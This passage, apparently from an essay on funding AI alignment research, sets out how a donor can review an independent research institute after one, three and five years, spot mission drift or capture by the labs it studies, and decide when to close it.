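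Esposito and Zhang also argue that private companies spend too little on keeping tests valid, because they receive only part of the benefit. A dedicated institution could do this work for everyone, as long as it didn't use the same tests to grade itself.

Berger says that perhaps 1% of the bets in a portfolio may produce nearly all its value. If each project independently had a 1% chance of major success, an institute with 20 projects would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of producing at least one. Most such institutes would produce none, even if they were well run. Reich agrees that demanding measurable results within a year discourages the risky work philanthropy is good for. But both men think it is dangerous to give up measurement, because a donor could then repeat a mistake for years without noticing.

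### Reviews after one, three and five years

A funder can still check whether the institution is making good decisions and whether anyone uses its work. The questions should change as the institution gets older.

| Review | What to look for | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | It has hired people who can lead research and signed agreements on model access and publication. Each project has a written description of what would count as failure. | A funder or company chose the first projects. Senior staff can't say what would change their minds. |
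| After three years | Researchers elsewhere have used or repeated some of its results. It has ended at least one project that wasn't working. | Every report is positive. Only its own staff and grantees cite the work. |
| After five years | An AI developer, regulator or research group has done something differently because of its work. It compares well with what other groups achieved for similar money. | Its best evidence is still its size, its reputation or the importance of the problem. |

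The first review should mostly not judge the institution by its discoveries. Even biologists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who had few restrictions on their funding, took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers. After three years, a theory group may have only a better definition or a convincing argument that a popular method won't work. Either would be valuable if other researchers accepted it.

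The funder should appoint reviewers before the results come in and pay them regardless of what they conclude. At least one reviewer should doubt the institution's approach. The reviewers should interview junior staff and people who have left, because a director is unlikely to volunteer that he dropped a project after a donor complained.

Mission drift is easiest to see in budgets and working hours. If an alignment institute spends a growing share of its time improving a product for customers, its purpose is changing even if its stated mission is not. OpenAI's early donors would have learned more from tracking how it used its staff and computing than from reading its promise to benefit humanity. A change of direction may also be good science, so the institution should explain in writing how the evidence supports the change before it spends much money on the new work.

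Reviewers can look for other signs of capture, where an institution starts to serve the people it is supposed to examine. They can compare drafts with published reports and count how often the institution softened its criticism after a company read the draft. They can check whether it criticises every lab except the one that gives it the best access. They should also ask how many staff are negotiating for jobs at the labs they test. None of these signs proves capture, but two or three together would justify a closer investigation.

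### When to close the institution

A funder deciding whether to close the institution should ask whether it would found the same one today, knowing what it has learned and what else the money could do. The answer is no if the main research bets have failed and the staff have no new idea as promising as other groups' work. It is also no if the institution can't get the access it needs, or if a company or ministry repeatedly blocks its findings and it has no way to resist. Success can also be a reason to close, since a regulator or university may eventually do the same work better. Five years without a major discovery is not a sufficient reason.

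A funder should not make this decision alone, because it may want to get rid of an awkward critic. An independent panel, like the one suggested earlier for an endowed institute, should publish a recommendation. The institution should have perhaps six months to answer it, unless there is an urgent security problem.

If the panel still recommends closure, the staff should spend part of the closing money writing up the projects that failed. Researchers rarely get credit for this, so they won't do it unless someone pays them. Without such a record, another group may spend several years and millions of dollars on an idea that has already failed.
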